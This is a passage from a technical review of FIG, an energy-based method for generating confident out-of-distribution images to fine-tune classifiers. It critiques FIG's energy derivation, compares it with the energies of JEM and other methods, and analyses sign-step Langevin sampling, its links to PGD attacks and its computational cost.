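3. The right-hand side equals $e^{-A}$, where $A = \log h - \log\left(\sum_y f_y e^{f_y} + e^{c-1}\right)$. An upper bound on G now requires a lower bound on A.
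4. For the first part of A, they use $\log h \ge \sum_y f_y$.
5. For the second part, they use the inequality log(1 + t) ≤ t, which removes the logarithm.

Combining the last two steps leaves a constant and the expression that FIG uses as its energy:

$$E_{\mathrm{FIG}}(x) = \sum_y f_y(x)\left(1 - e^{f_y(x)}\right)$$

Zhao and colleagues drop the constant and sample from $e^{-E_{\mathrm{FIG}}}/Z$. The exponential of a large logit can be too large for a computer to represent, so they divide every logit by 5 before computing the energy.

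### What is wrong with the derivation

Step 4 is false in general. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to Jensen's inequality, but that inequality concerns the mean of the logits, not their sum:

$$\log \sum_y e^{f_y} \ge \log K + \frac{1}{K}\sum_y f_y$$

The published inequality fails when all ten logits equal 1, because the left-hand side is log(10e) = 3.30 and the sum of the logits is 10. In the correct inequality, the right-hand side is 2.30 + 1 = 3.30, so the two sides are equal.

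Step 5 contains a sign error. Setting t to the bracket minus 1 in the inequality should give $\sum_y f_y e^{f_y} + e^{c-1} - 1$, but the paper has $\sum_y f_y e^{f_y} - e^{c-1} + 1$. The error is harmless because it affects only a constant, which doesn't change the density, and the paper's final expression has the correct constant.

Oddly, the final inequality is true for all logits despite the false step:

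$$c - H(x) \le e^{-E_{\mathrm{FIG}}(x)} \cdot \exp\left(e^{c-1} - 1\right)$$

The inequality holds trivially. For any nonzero f, f and 1 − $e^f$ have opposite signs, so the product f(1 − $e^f$) is never positive and $e^{-E_{\mathrm{FIG}}}$ is at least 1. With ten classes and c = log 10, the left-hand side is at most 2.30, while the constant on the right is already 14.6. The inequality would hold for any energy that is never positive, even one unrelated to the classifier.

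A tighter bound wouldn't necessarily help either, because an upper bound can be very large at an input where G is zero, and a sampler that follows the bound will go to that input.

The bounds are also unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues introduce them because they cannot write down the normalised version of G, but they cannot write down the normalised version of their replacement either. Langevin dynamics needs only a gradient. For the original density this is

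$$\nabla \log G(x) = -\frac{\nabla H(x)}{c - H(x)}$$

and backpropagation can compute it in the same way as the gradient of FIG's energy. FIG's energy is best regarded as a heuristic, to be judged by the inputs it finds.

### Confident and unsure outputs under each energy

A three-class classifier is almost certain of the first class when its logits are (10, 0, 0), and as unsure as it can be when they are (10, 10, 10). An energy function for finding confident inputs should therefore be lower for (10, 0, 0) than for (10, 10, 10).

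| Logits | Confidence | Entropy | JEM's energy | FIG's energy | FIG's energy, logits divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.9999 | 0.001 | −10.00 | −220,255 | −12.8 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 0.333 | 1.099 | −11.10 | −660,764 | −38.3 |
| (8, 8, 8) | 0.333 | 1.099 | −9.10 | −71,519 | −19.0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 1.099 | −1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| (−10, −10, −10) | 0.333 | 1.099 | 8.90 | −30.0 | −5.2 |

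JEM's energy and FIG's energy are both lower for an input with logits (10, 10, 10) than for one with logits (10, 0, 0), so Zhao and colleagues' objection to JEM applies even more strongly to their own energy. Under JEM's energy, the first input is three times as probable as the second. Under the version of FIG's energy that they use in practice, it is about $10^{11}$ times as probable.

Dividing by 5, which looks like a numerical precaution, makes this worse. The exponential makes one very large logit outweigh several moderately large ones, and dividing the logits weakens this effect. Before the division, the energy is lower for (10, 0, 0) than for (8, 8, 8), as it should be, but afterwards the order reverses. With ten classes, the energy after division is lower for ten logits of 4.5 than for one logit of 10 and nine of 0.

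The last two rows show another difference. JEM's energy depends roughly on how large the largest logit is, so it rises steadily as all the logits fall. FIG's energy depends roughly on how far the logits are from zero. It is highest when every logit is zero and decreases in both directions, although much more slowly on the negative side.

### Why trained classifiers can still yield confident samples

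The table treats the logits as free to take any values, but in a trained network they are restricted. An important case is when they add up to zero, because both energies are then highest exactly where the classifier is completely unsure. Logits that add up to zero can be equal only when they are all 0, and FIG's energy is at its maximum there. JEM's energy is too, because the sum of the exponentials of K numbers that add up to zero is at least K.

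Ordinary training tends to keep the sum of the logits close to zero. For one training image, the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is p(k | x) for an incorrect class k and p(k | x) − 1 for the correct one. These derivatives add up to zero over the classes. The last layer computes each logit by multiplying the network's internal features by a weight vector for that class, so the changes to the weight vectors in a gradient descent step also add up to zero. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the average of the weight vectors therefore stays where it was at the start of training.

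Random initial weights usually have a small average. If that average stays small, the logits add up to nearly zero for most inputs, even those unlike the training data, because the sum is small due to the weights rather than the particular input. Fine-tuning with an entropy penalty doesn't change this, since the derivatives of any loss that depends only on the class probabilities sum to zero across the logits. Optimisers that rescale each weight's update separately, such as Adam, can break the exact cancellation.

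The fixed sum also explains why, as Liu and colleagues note, ordinary training lowers JEM's energy on ID data. The loss falls only when the gap between the correct logit and the others grows, so raising all the logits equally would not reduce it. With the sum fixed, the gap can grow only if the correct logit rises, which lowers JEM's energy.

Rounding errors can undo the cancellation. Liu, Cao and colleagues studied networks trained without regularisation long after they classify every training example correctly. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct logit leads the others by about 16, its derivative rounds to exactly zero, but the tiny derivatives of the other classes do not. The average weight vector then starts to drift, and in their experiments even the logits of the correct classes became strongly negative. This kind of shift changes both energies but not the classifier's confidence.

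Even when the logits sum to zero, low energy does not distinguish one winning class from a tie between two. With logits (10, 10, −20), the classifier is split evenly between two classes, while with (10, −5, −5) it is confident in one. JEM's energy is −10.7 for the tie and −10.0 for the confident logits. FIG's energy, with the division by 5, is −29.5 for the tie and −14.0 for the confident logits.

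In neural collapse, the idealised end state of long training, such ties do not occur. The features of all training images in a class converge to a single point, and the class points lie at equal angles around their common centre. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) derives the resulting logits. The correct class has a positive logit, and each of the other K − 1 classes has that value divided by −(K − 1). With ten classes, the logits might be one 9 and nine −1s, which gives a confidence of 0.9996. As long as the logits follow this pattern, lower energy and higher confidence go together. But the pattern describes the training images, and a chain that starts from noise may reach quite different features.

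The direction of the downhill steps probably matters as well. The derivative of JEM's energy with respect to logit y is −p(y | x), so

$$-\nabla E_{\mathrm{JEM}}(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\nabla f_y(x)$$

The step is a weighted sum of the directions that raise each logit, and the most likely class has the largest weight. If two logits are 10 and 5, the first has 148 times the weight of the second, so a small initial lead tends to grow. FIG's energy has a weaker version of this tendency. After the division by 5, a logit of 10 has only 4.8 times the weight of a logit of 5. The network limits this effect, because changing the pixels to raise one logit generally changes the others too.

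Zhao and colleagues' measurements suggest that these tendencies are strong enough in at least some networks. When fine-tuning began, a ResNet-18 (a common image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN had an average confidence close to 1 on the generated images. This result supports FIG's energy better than the derivation does. It does not show that the energy is a good choice among the alternatives, because their main comparisons are with other training methods rather than other energies.

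### Energies that target confidence directly

The simplest alternative is the entropy itself, multiplied by a positive constant β:

$$E(x) = \beta H(x)$$

Entropy depends only on the class probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it, and it is lowest where the classifier is certain. Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, used low entropy as a target before FIG. They trained a generative adversarial network to produce OOD inputs on which the classifier had low entropy, and trained the classifier to have high entropy on them. A Langevin sampler avoids the need to train a second network as the generator.

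Entropy has two weaknesses as an energy. One is that its gradient disappears when the classifier is completely unsure. The derivative of H with respect to logit y is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial f_y} = -p(y \mid x)\left(\log p(y \mid x) + H(x)\right)$$

which is zero for every y when all the classes are equally likely. A chain that starts at such an input has only noise to move it. This becomes a problem once training has succeeded in making the classifier unsure about noise images, from which the chains start.

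The other weakness is that the entropy varies too little. With ten classes it ranges from 0 to 2.30, so at β = 1 the most confident input is only ten times as probable as the least confident one. Differences in volume can be far larger than that. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and restricting each to 99% of its range reduces the volume by a factor of about $3 \times 10^{13}$. If confident inputs occupy even a slightly smaller range in each dimension, most of the probability will fall on uncertain ones. The density c − H(x) that FIG starts from has the same defect. With c = log 10, an input with half the maximum entropy still has half the density of an input the classifier is certain about. A larger β corrects this, and so does the reduced noise that practitioners use, because it lowers the sampler's temperature.

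A different approach is to choose a class y for each chain and use minus the logarithm of its probability:

$$E_y(x) = -\log p(y \mid x) = -f_y(x) + \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

The energy −log p(y|x) is the ordinary training loss with y as the label, except that the sampler changes the pixels instead of the weights. It equals JEM's energy for the pair (x, y) minus JEM's energy for x alone, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it. For y = 1, the energy is 0.0001 when the logits are (10, 0, 0) and 1.10 when they are (10, 10, 10), so the confident output has the lower energy.

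The gradient of $E_y$ is not zero when all the classes are equally likely, so a chain can move away from a starting point where the classifier is unsure. With ten classes, the derivative at such a point is −0.9 with respect to the logit of class y and 0.1 with respect to each of the others. The gradient fades only as the probability of class y approaches 1, when the search has succeeded. Grathwohl and colleagues used this objective in one of their robustness tests, starting from noise and changing the image until a classifier assigned more than 90% probability to "car".

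The chosen logit alone, used as the energy −$f_y(x)$, does not measure confidence because it ignores the other logits. For y = 1, the logits (10, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 10) have the same energy, although the classifier is confident only in the first case. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) describes Langevin sampling with this energy, and Grathwohl and colleagues tried it when training JEM. It gave more attractive images than $E_{\mathrm{JEM}}$, but the resulting classifier was slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10, at 91.2% instead of 92.9%.

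| Energy | Changes when every logit rises equally? | Effect of a downhill step on the logits when all are equal |
|---|---|---|
| JEM: $-\log\sum_k e^{f_k}$ | Yes | Raises them all equally |
| FIG: $\sum_k f_k(1 - e^{f_k})$ | Yes | Moves them all away from zero equally |
| Chosen logit: $-f_y$ | Yes | Raises the chosen logit |
| Entropy: $H$ | No | None |
| Chosen probability: $-\log p(y \mid x)$ | No | Raises the chosen logit and lowers the others |

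The right-hand column assumes that a step can change each logit independently. In a real network, a step that would raise them all equally under that assumption may still favour one class.

Of these energies, $-\log p(y \mid x)$ seems the best for finding confident errors. It measures the classifier's confidence in class $y$, and it provides a useful gradient even when that confidence is low. Choosing $y$ at random for each chain also spreads the search over the classes, though some chains may be assigned a class that is hard to reach from where they started. EOW-Softmax, which samples in feature space, instead uses an extra class to define its energy.

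### Why the inputs have to stay in a bounded range

An energy defines a probability distribution only if Z is finite. Bounded pixel values guarantee this, but Z is infinite for most of the energies above if inputs can be arbitrarily large.

JEM's energy can fail to define a probability distribution when inputs are unbounded. For a one-dimensional classifier with logits $f_1(x) = x$ and $f_2(x) = -x$, $e^{-E_{\mathrm{JEM}}(x)} = e^x + e^{-x}$, which grows exponentially in both directions, so its integral over the whole line is infinite. Langevin chains do not converge to a stationary distribution, because far from zero the drift moves them outward by close to ε/2 per step. If inputs are restricted to the interval from −1 to 1, the integral is 4.70 and the energy defines a proper distribution to sample from.

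Real networks behave in much the same way, because the logits of a ReLU network become linear far from the data. If the logits sum to zero, no further assumption is needed, because the sum of their exponentials is at least K at every input, and any function with a positive lower bound has an infinite integral over an infinite space. FIG's energy has the same problem for every network, since $e^{-E_{\mathrm{FIG}}}$ is never below 1. So does the entropy, since $e^{-\beta H}$ is never below $K^{-\beta}$. For $-\log p(y \mid x)$, Z is infinite if the logit of class y has the largest slope over a range of directions, because the probability of y then tends to 1 in each of those directions.

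*Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, demonstrates the effect with three clusters of points in a plane. An ordinary classifier separated the clusters perfectly, but $e^{-E_{\mathrm{JEM}}}$ increased with distance from the data. The same happened in networks with JEM-style training when the classification loss had too much weight. The thesis concludes that such a network probably doesn't define a valid distribution.

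The thesis also tests a change of architecture that reverses the trend. The network's last layer multiplies the non-negative features from a ReLU by weights that are all negative. If any feature keeps growing along a ray from the origin, every logit falls without limit, so JEM's energy rises and the density tends to zero. This doesn't quite prove that Z is finite, because the features may stop growing along some rays. In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data, the change raised the area under the precision-recall curve for detection (higher is better) from 46.5 to 71.0.

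The same architecture would not fix FIG's energy, which also falls when the logits become very negative. It would not stop the classifier from being confident far away either, because the differences between the logits can still grow along a ray even while the logits themselves fall.

Bounding the pixel values solves the problem for all of these energies. Zhao and colleagues keep every pixel value between −1 and 1, the range of the normalised training images. Without these bounds, a chain could also often make a classifier confident simply by scaling up its input, and the result would not be an image.

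Much of the probability may still lie near the walls of the box. Suppose the energy is −10x for a single pixel value x between −1 and 1. The density is then proportional to $e^{10x}$, and 63% of the probability lies between 0.9 and 1, the top 5% of the range. If the energy keeps falling toward the edge in many dimensions, typical samples will contain many nearly saturated pixels. The distribution is valid, but its shape depends on the limits of the box as well as on the classifier.

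## How the sampler is run in practice

Unlike standard Langevin dynamics, FIG's sampler uses only the sign of the gradient, confines pixel values to a fixed range and usually stops within 100 steps. Its images therefore do not follow the distribution defined by FIG's energy, but these shortcuts help explain why the chains reach high confidence so quickly.

### FIG's algorithm line by line

Zhao and colleagues generate each image as follows.

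1. Draw every pixel value independently from the uniform distribution between −1 and 1, and set the step size ε to 0.1.
2. Draw Gaussian noise z with variance ε for every pixel value.
3. Update the image:

$$x_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(x_{t-1} - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla \hat{E}(x_{t-1})\big) + z_t,\; -1,\; 1\right)$$

4. Multiply ε by 0.9 after every 100 steps.
5. Repeat from line 2 until the classifier's confidence levels off, then output the image.

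Here $\hat{E}$ is FIG's energy with the logits divided by 5. The sign function replaces each component of the gradient with 1 or −1, and clipping moves any value outside the range to the nearest limit. Zhao and colleagues take the sign step from methods for generating adversarial examples. They say it makes sampling more efficient and prevents exploding gradients, which are a risk because the energy contains exponentials of the logits.

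With ε = 0.1, the drift moves each pixel value by exactly 0.05 per step, while the noise has a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32. Without clipping, the accumulated drift would take 40 steps to equal the standard deviation of the accumulated noise. Both would then be about 2, the full width of the permitted range.

The decay has no effect on a chain of fewer than 100 steps, but it reduces ε to about 0.000003 by the end of the 10,000-step chains that Zhao and colleagues used to produce images for inspection. It doesn't lower the temperature, because the drift and the variance of the noise shrink in proportion. But it shrinks the steps too fast for the convergence argument of Welling and Teh, which Zhao and colleagues cite. That argument requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum, and here they add up to at most 100 × (0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + …) = 100.

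Zhao and colleagues stop the chain when the classifier's confidence stops changing, rather than when the samples have converged to a distribution. They argue that only confident images need to be penalised, so there is no reason to continue after that point. Their algorithm does not specify how small a change in confidence counts as convergence. Because the rule ignores how high the confidence is, a chain can stop at an image about which the classifier is unsure.

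### What the sign step does to the target

Taking the sign discards the size of the gradient, which carries the information about how deep an energy minimum is. Suppose a one-dimensional energy has a single minimum at x*. The sign of its slope is −1 to the left of x* and 1 to the right, which is also the slope of |x − x*|. For small steps and without clipping, the chain therefore settles near

$$p(x) \propto e^{-|x - x^*|}$$

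The result is the same whether the energy is $100(x-x^*)^2$ or $0.001(x-x^*)^2$. The average distance from the minimum in this distribution is 1, half the width of FIG's pixel range, so for a single pixel the limits of the range matter at least as much as the gradient.

When the energy has two minima, the chain spends more time in the wider valley. Suppose the energy on the interval from −1 to 1 has minima at −0.6 and 0.4, separated by a peak at −0.4. For small steps, a chain with reflecting walls spends about 78% of its time to the right of the peak. That share would be the same even if the left minimum had an energy of −100 and the right one −1.

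In more than one dimension, the chain still has a long-run distribution, but there is usually no formula for it in terms of the energy. The vector of signs is generally not the gradient of any function, so the chain isn't Langevin dynamics for a different energy either.

For each pixel, a sign step is equivalent to an ordinary step at a temperature equal to the size of the gradient, g. An ordinary step needs a drift coefficient of h = ε/(2g) to move the pixel by ε/2, and the noise scale is s = √ε, so the temperature s²/(2h) equals g. Sign steps therefore make the sampler colder where the gradient is below 1 and hotter where it is above 1.

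Sign steps also make the entropy itself a more practical energy. Replacing an energy with an increasing function of it changes the gradient's length but not the signs of its components. Therefore, the entropy H, a multiple βH, and the energy −log(c − H) of the density FIG starts from all produce the same chain. The entropy's narrow range no longer matters, and a very small gradient still gives a full step.

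### How small shifts add up to high confidence

The chains can make progress even when the noise is six times as large as the drift in every pixel, because only the drift is coordinated across pixels.

Consider one pixel whose gradient always has the same sign, so that the drift always pushes it upward. With reflecting walls at −1 and 1 and small steps, its long-run density is proportional to $e^x$, and its mean is

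$$\frac{\int_{-1}^{1} x e^{x}\,dx}{\int_{-1}^{1} e^{x}\,dx} = \coth(1) - 1 \approx 0.31$$

The mean shifts by 0.31 from its starting value of 0, and the standard deviation falls only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.53. The pixel still looks random, and so does an image made of such pixels.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the gap between their logits is a linear function of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with every weight either 1/32 or −1/32. For uniform random images, the gap has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The energy is minus the gap, so low energy means confidence in the first class.

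One sign step raises the gap by 0.05 × 3,072/32 = 4.8. The noise changes the gap by only about 0.55, because random changes in thousands of pixels mostly cancel out. The table shows where different samplers settle, again assuming small steps and reflecting walls.

| Sampler | Mean gap | Standard deviation of the gap | Confidence at the mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random start) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
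| Ordinary Langevin, temperature 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Sign steps with noise | 30 | 0.9 | above 0.9999 |
| Sign steps without noise | 96 | 0 | above 0.9999 |

In this example, a correct sampler would mostly produce images that the classifier is not very confident about. Sign steps change this by lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/32, because the gradient has size 1/32 in every pixel.

The example also suggests why 10 to 100 steps are enough. The noise is large compared with the range, so a pixel's distribution adjusts quickly. With reflecting walls, the shift in the mean is about three-quarters complete after 10 steps and almost complete after 30.

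FIG clips pixel values instead of reflecting them, so a value that would leave the range is set to the limit. In the long run, about a fifth of the upward-drifting pixels are at 1. Clipping raises the mean shift to roughly 0.4, which makes the confidence even higher.

Real classifiers are not linear, and the signs change as the image changes, so the shifts add up less neatly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) still used the same reasoning to explain why classifiers are easy to fool. It introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel of an image by the same small amount in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. One network misclassified 89.4% of these images, with average confidence of 97.6%.

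*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly where piecewise linear networks change slope along a line through the input space. Normal images and their adversarial versions lay in different linear regions, and the networks changed slope more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that these results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation.

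This is good evidence against treating a real network as one linear function, and the gap of 30 should not be taken literally. But a logit can change slope many times and still rise overall. FIG also recalculates the gradient at each step, so it doesn't need the network to be linear over the entire path. Zhao and colleagues measured an average confidence of nearly 1 when fine-tuning began, which suggests that the shifts do add up in practice.

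### Small noise and replay buffers

JEM and the EBMs of Du and Mordatch also use shortcuts, but nearly opposite ones. Their samplers keep most or all of the information about gradient size, add very little noise, and continue old chains instead of always starting new ones.

| | FIG | JEM | Du and Mordatch (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of pixel values in the data | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
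| Starting image | Uniform noise | Stored sample (95%) or uniform noise (5%) | Stored sample (95%) or uniform noise (5%) |
| Steps per round | Usually 10 to 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Drift per pixel | 0.05 | Equal to the gradient | 10 times the gradient, at most 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Grathwohl and colleagues report JEM's step size as 1 in one place and 2 in another, but the two agree, because only the second formula halves the step size. The drift coefficient is h = 1 either way. With noise of s = 0.01, the temperature is

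$$\frac{s^2}{2h} = \frac{0.01^2}{2} = 0.00005$$

At this temperature, an image whose energy is 0.001 lower would be about $5 \times 10^8$ times as probable. The temperature is only nominal, because h = 1 may be too large for the formula to hold, but it shows how close the sampler is to plain gradient descent. At a temperature of 1, the same drift would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.41 in every pixel, which would wipe out the image at each step.

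Du and Mordatch clip each component of the gradient to a magnitude of 0.01 and multiply it by 10. Where a component is clipped, the update is a step of 0.1 that depends only on the component's sign, and it is 20 times the standard deviation of the noise. Where there is no clipping, the nominal temperature is about 0.000001. In FIG, by contrast, the noise is six times the drift.

Du and Mordatch also report that with a little noise, chains first produced many different images of lower quality and then converged on a small set of good ones. With more noise, the chains moved slowly from one image to another, which gave more variety but worse images. During training, very low noise gave poor results, while high noise helped exploration at first and then caused the sampler to fail. These observations are informal and do not come from controlled comparisons, but they fit the temperature formula.

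JEM and Du and Mordatch's method both store finished samples in a replay buffer of about 10,000 images. Each round of sampling usually starts from a stored sample and returns its result to the buffer, so a chain can continue over many training updates. Each round has a 5% chance of starting a new chain instead, so the average chain lasts about 20 rounds, which is 400 steps for JEM and 1,200 for Du and Mordatch. The network's weights change between rounds, so this isn't the same as running a single long chain on a fixed energy function.

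Without a buffer, Grathwohl and colleagues needed at least 80 steps per update to train JEM, and training still became unstable eventually. With the buffer, they needed only 20 steps, but training was less stable than with fresh 80-step chains. The buffer also caused young chains on CIFAR-10 to produce frogs almost always and old chains to produce cars almost always, so the network was using a chain's age to determine what it depicted. They recommend fresh chains when there is enough computing power.

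FIG starts every chain from noise and needs a buffer less than JEM does. JEM has to compare its training images with samples that have reached low energy, which takes many steps. FIG only needs images to which the current classifier assigns high confidence, and sign steps can find these quickly.

### Short chains as learned generators

Short chains started from noise can work well even when the aim is realistic images. Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, trained an EBM with chains that always started from uniform noise and ran for a fixed number of steps, up to 100. (MCMC, or Markov chain Monte Carlo, is a family of samplers that includes Langevin dynamics.) After training, the chains produced realistic images, although they had not converged to the distribution the energy defines.

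Nijkamp and colleagues call a short chain that doesn't converge a "wrong sampler of a wrong model". They suggest discarding the energy-based distribution and treating the short chain as the model. A chain of K steps is then a generator with K layers that turns a noise image into a picture. Because the chain doesn't mix, the picture depends strongly on the initial noise. They could blend one generated face into another by changing that noise gradually, and reconstruct a given photograph by searching for the right noise. Neither would be possible with a converged chain, because its output doesn't depend on where it starts.

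The network learns to adapt the size of its gradient to the length of the chain it trains with. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient size was 7.78 with 5 steps and 0.49 with 100. The product of gradient size and number of steps rose only from 39 to 49, although the number of steps rose twentyfold. Image quality improved with longer chains. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, fell from 213 to 64.

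A companion study, *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2019), explains this pattern. It found that training adjusts the gradient until the total distance a chain travels matches the typical distance between a noise image and a real one. The chains follow almost straight paths and are near realistic images when they reach their last step. If they run longer, the images become oversaturated and their energy falls well below that of real photographs. This kind of training does not need the noise that Langevin sampling adds at each step, and Nijkamp and colleagues switched it off in their short-chain experiments.

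Getting chains to converge took much more work. For 32 × 32 images with pixel values between −1 and 1, Nijkamp and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.015 and the matching drift for a temperature of 1. They needed 500 steps per update when continuing stored chains and about 20,000 when starting from noise. Step counts this high are not surprising, since a random walk with steps of 0.015 needs about 4,400 steps to travel a distance of 1. FIG's noise is 21 times as large, so individual pixels can change much faster, but it is far too coarse for sampling realistic images.

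Only part of this applies to FIG. A short chain still defines its own distribution, which depends on the starting images, the step size and the stopping rule as well as on the energy. FIG trains the classifier on samples from that distribution, although Zhao and colleagues write the training objective as an average over the energy-based distribution. However, FIG starts from a classifier that has never trained on its own chains, so it has not learned to make them stop near realistic images. FIG's heavy noise also replaces most of the initial pixel values within a few dozen steps, whereas a noiseless chain preserves the influence of its starting image.

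The classifier could learn to make these particular chains fail, for example by making the gradient misleading near noise images, while still making confident errors on other images. A good test would be to search the fine-tuned classifier for such errors again, with different starting points and more steps.

### Comparison with adversarial attacks

FIG's update is very close to projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for finding adversarial examples. As *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attacks, implements it, PGD adds uniform noise between −r and r to a real image and then repeats

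$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla \ell(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here ℓ is the classifier's loss for the correct label y, α is the step size, and Π clips each pixel to within r of its value in the original image. Suppose the original image is grey, with every pixel at 0, and r is 1. The starting image is then uniform noise between −1 and 1, and Π is the same as FIG's clipping. Setting α to 0.05 and replacing the loss with the negative of FIG's energy then gives FIG's update without the Gaussian noise.

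*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives a general form of PGD, which moves in the steepest direction under the attacker's chosen measure of distance. If no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, that direction is the sign of the gradient, and a step along it increases the loss as much as the limit allows, to a first approximation. Sign steps are therefore a sensible choice for optimisation, even though they distort a sampler's target distribution.

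PGD on its own is a search over images. It becomes part of a min-max problem in adversarial training, where PGD changes the image to raise the loss and training then changes the weights to lower it. FIG as a whole also alternates between a search and a training step that counteracts it. Grathwohl and colleagues point out the same similarity between adversarial training and EBM training. Zhao and colleagues therefore make a misleading comparison when they describe Langevin dynamics as "significantly different" from PGD because it looks for a local optimum while PGD looks for a saddle point of a min-max problem.

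More importantly, FIG can reach any image in the permitted range, whereas an ordinary attack stays close to a real image and so usually produces a picture of a known class. FIG also minimises energy instead of aiming for a wrong label, and low energy in practice tends to mean high confidence in any class.

The other difference is the Gaussian noise. In the linear example, sign steps without noise push every pixel to one of its limits within 40 steps, and every chain ends at the same image. Adding noise reduces the final gap from 96 to 30, which barely changes the confidence, but each chain ends at a different image. That variety is useful when the images serve as training data.

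Research on adversarial attacks offers some indirect support for adding randomness. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) made PGD attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 stronger by randomizing the step size, with no extra computation. They argue that attacks without restarts explore too little of the image space and are too sensitive to the choice of step size. However, Langevin sampling adds independent noise to each pixel, which is different from randomizing the step size, and they measured how often the attacks fooled the classifier, not how varied the images were.

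Random starting points have more direct support. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from several random starts, especially against classifiers trained to resist them. This matters for FIG, whose later chains run on a classifier already trained on samples from earlier ones. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that random starts also helped prevent gradient masking during training with one-step attacks. Gradient masking makes a classifier appear robust because its gradients no longer lead the attack to inputs it misclassifies.

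A proper sampler can also serve as an attack. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) derives a Langevin sampler for adversarial perturbations from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the same derivation. Methods can therefore range from optimisation to sampling, depending on the amount of noise relative to the drift. By that measure, JEM's sampler is closer to an attack than FIG's, even though FIG borrows its update from an attack.

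## What makes sampling slow and what has been tried to speed it up

Each Langevin step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the steps in a chain must run one after another. FIG limits the computation by drawing few samples and stopping early. Most of JEM's training time goes to sampling, which researchers have tried to speed up with other samplers, noise-free searches and generator networks. Most of these changes were meant to improve JEM's images or its stability. In a search for confident errors, short chains may also fail to reach many of the errors.

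### Counting the passes

Each Langevin step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, the same as ordinary training on one image. A method that draws r samples per training image and runs each chain for T steps therefore adds rT pairs of passes to the one pair that training already needs.

JEM draws one sample per training image, while FIG draws one for every ten. Zhao and colleagues tried ratios from 0 to 1 and found that detection stopped improving above 0.1. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (Knopov, 2026) retrained JEM with 40-step chains instead of the original 20 because longer chains make training more stable.

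| Method | Samples per training image | Steps per sample | Added pairs of passes per training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIG, shortest chains | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| FIG, longest chains | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| JEM, original setting | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| JEM, Knopov's setting | 1 | 40 | 40 |

This count somewhat overstates the computation sampling needs. In training, the backward pass computes gradients for both the network's internal values and its weights, and each takes about as much work as a forward pass. A sampler doesn't need the gradients for the weights, so a Langevin step takes about two-thirds as much work as a training step. By this measure, FIG's longest chains add about 6.7 times the work of ordinary training instead of ten.

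FIG samples only while fine-tuning an already trained classifier, but JEM samples from the start of training. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training set (an epoch) took Knopov about 14 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and a full run took 27 to 31 hours. If every forward-backward pass through the network takes equally long, about 95% of that time went into sampling. More GPUs could run more chains at once, but no chain would finish sooner, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Each step can be made faster, for example by running the chains on compressed images, as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) does for a JEM trained on ImageNet.

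### FIG's throughput

Zhao and colleagues generated 556 images a second with a ResNet-18 at CIFAR-10's resolution of 32 × 32 pixels. At that rate, generating the 5,000 samples for one pass through the 50,000 training images takes nine seconds. For MiniImageNet, a 100-class dataset with images of 224 × 224 pixels, they generated 222 images a second.

The larger images have 49 times as many pixels but take only 2.5 times as long to sample. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to early stopping, but chains stop early at both sizes, so the explanation works only if chains on the larger images stop after far fewer steps. The throughput figures don't show whether this happens, because they combine the number of steps with the time per step.

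The architecture is a more likely explanation. ResNet-18 commonly comes in two versions. The ImageNet version shrinks a 224 × 224 image to a 56 × 56 grid before most of the computation, while the CIFAR version keeps the full 32 × 32 grid. The ImageNet version needs about 1.81 billion multiplications per image and the CIFAR version 0.56 billion, a ratio of 3.3. If Zhao and colleagues used these two versions, chains of equal length would take about 3.3 times as long on the larger images. The measured ratio could be lower, at 2.5, because GPUs tend to run more efficiently on larger arrays.

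If the version was the same at both image sizes, the work per step would rise by a factor of about 49, and the chains on large images would have to be about 20 times shorter to match the measurement. But the chains take between 10 and 100 steps, so their lengths can differ by a factor of ten at most. Early stopping is therefore either unnecessary to explain the measurement or insufficient to do so. Recording the number of steps at each size would show how much early stopping contributes.

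### Stiffness

An energy function is stiff if it curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The most sharply curved direction limits the step size, so progress is slow in the gently curved ones.

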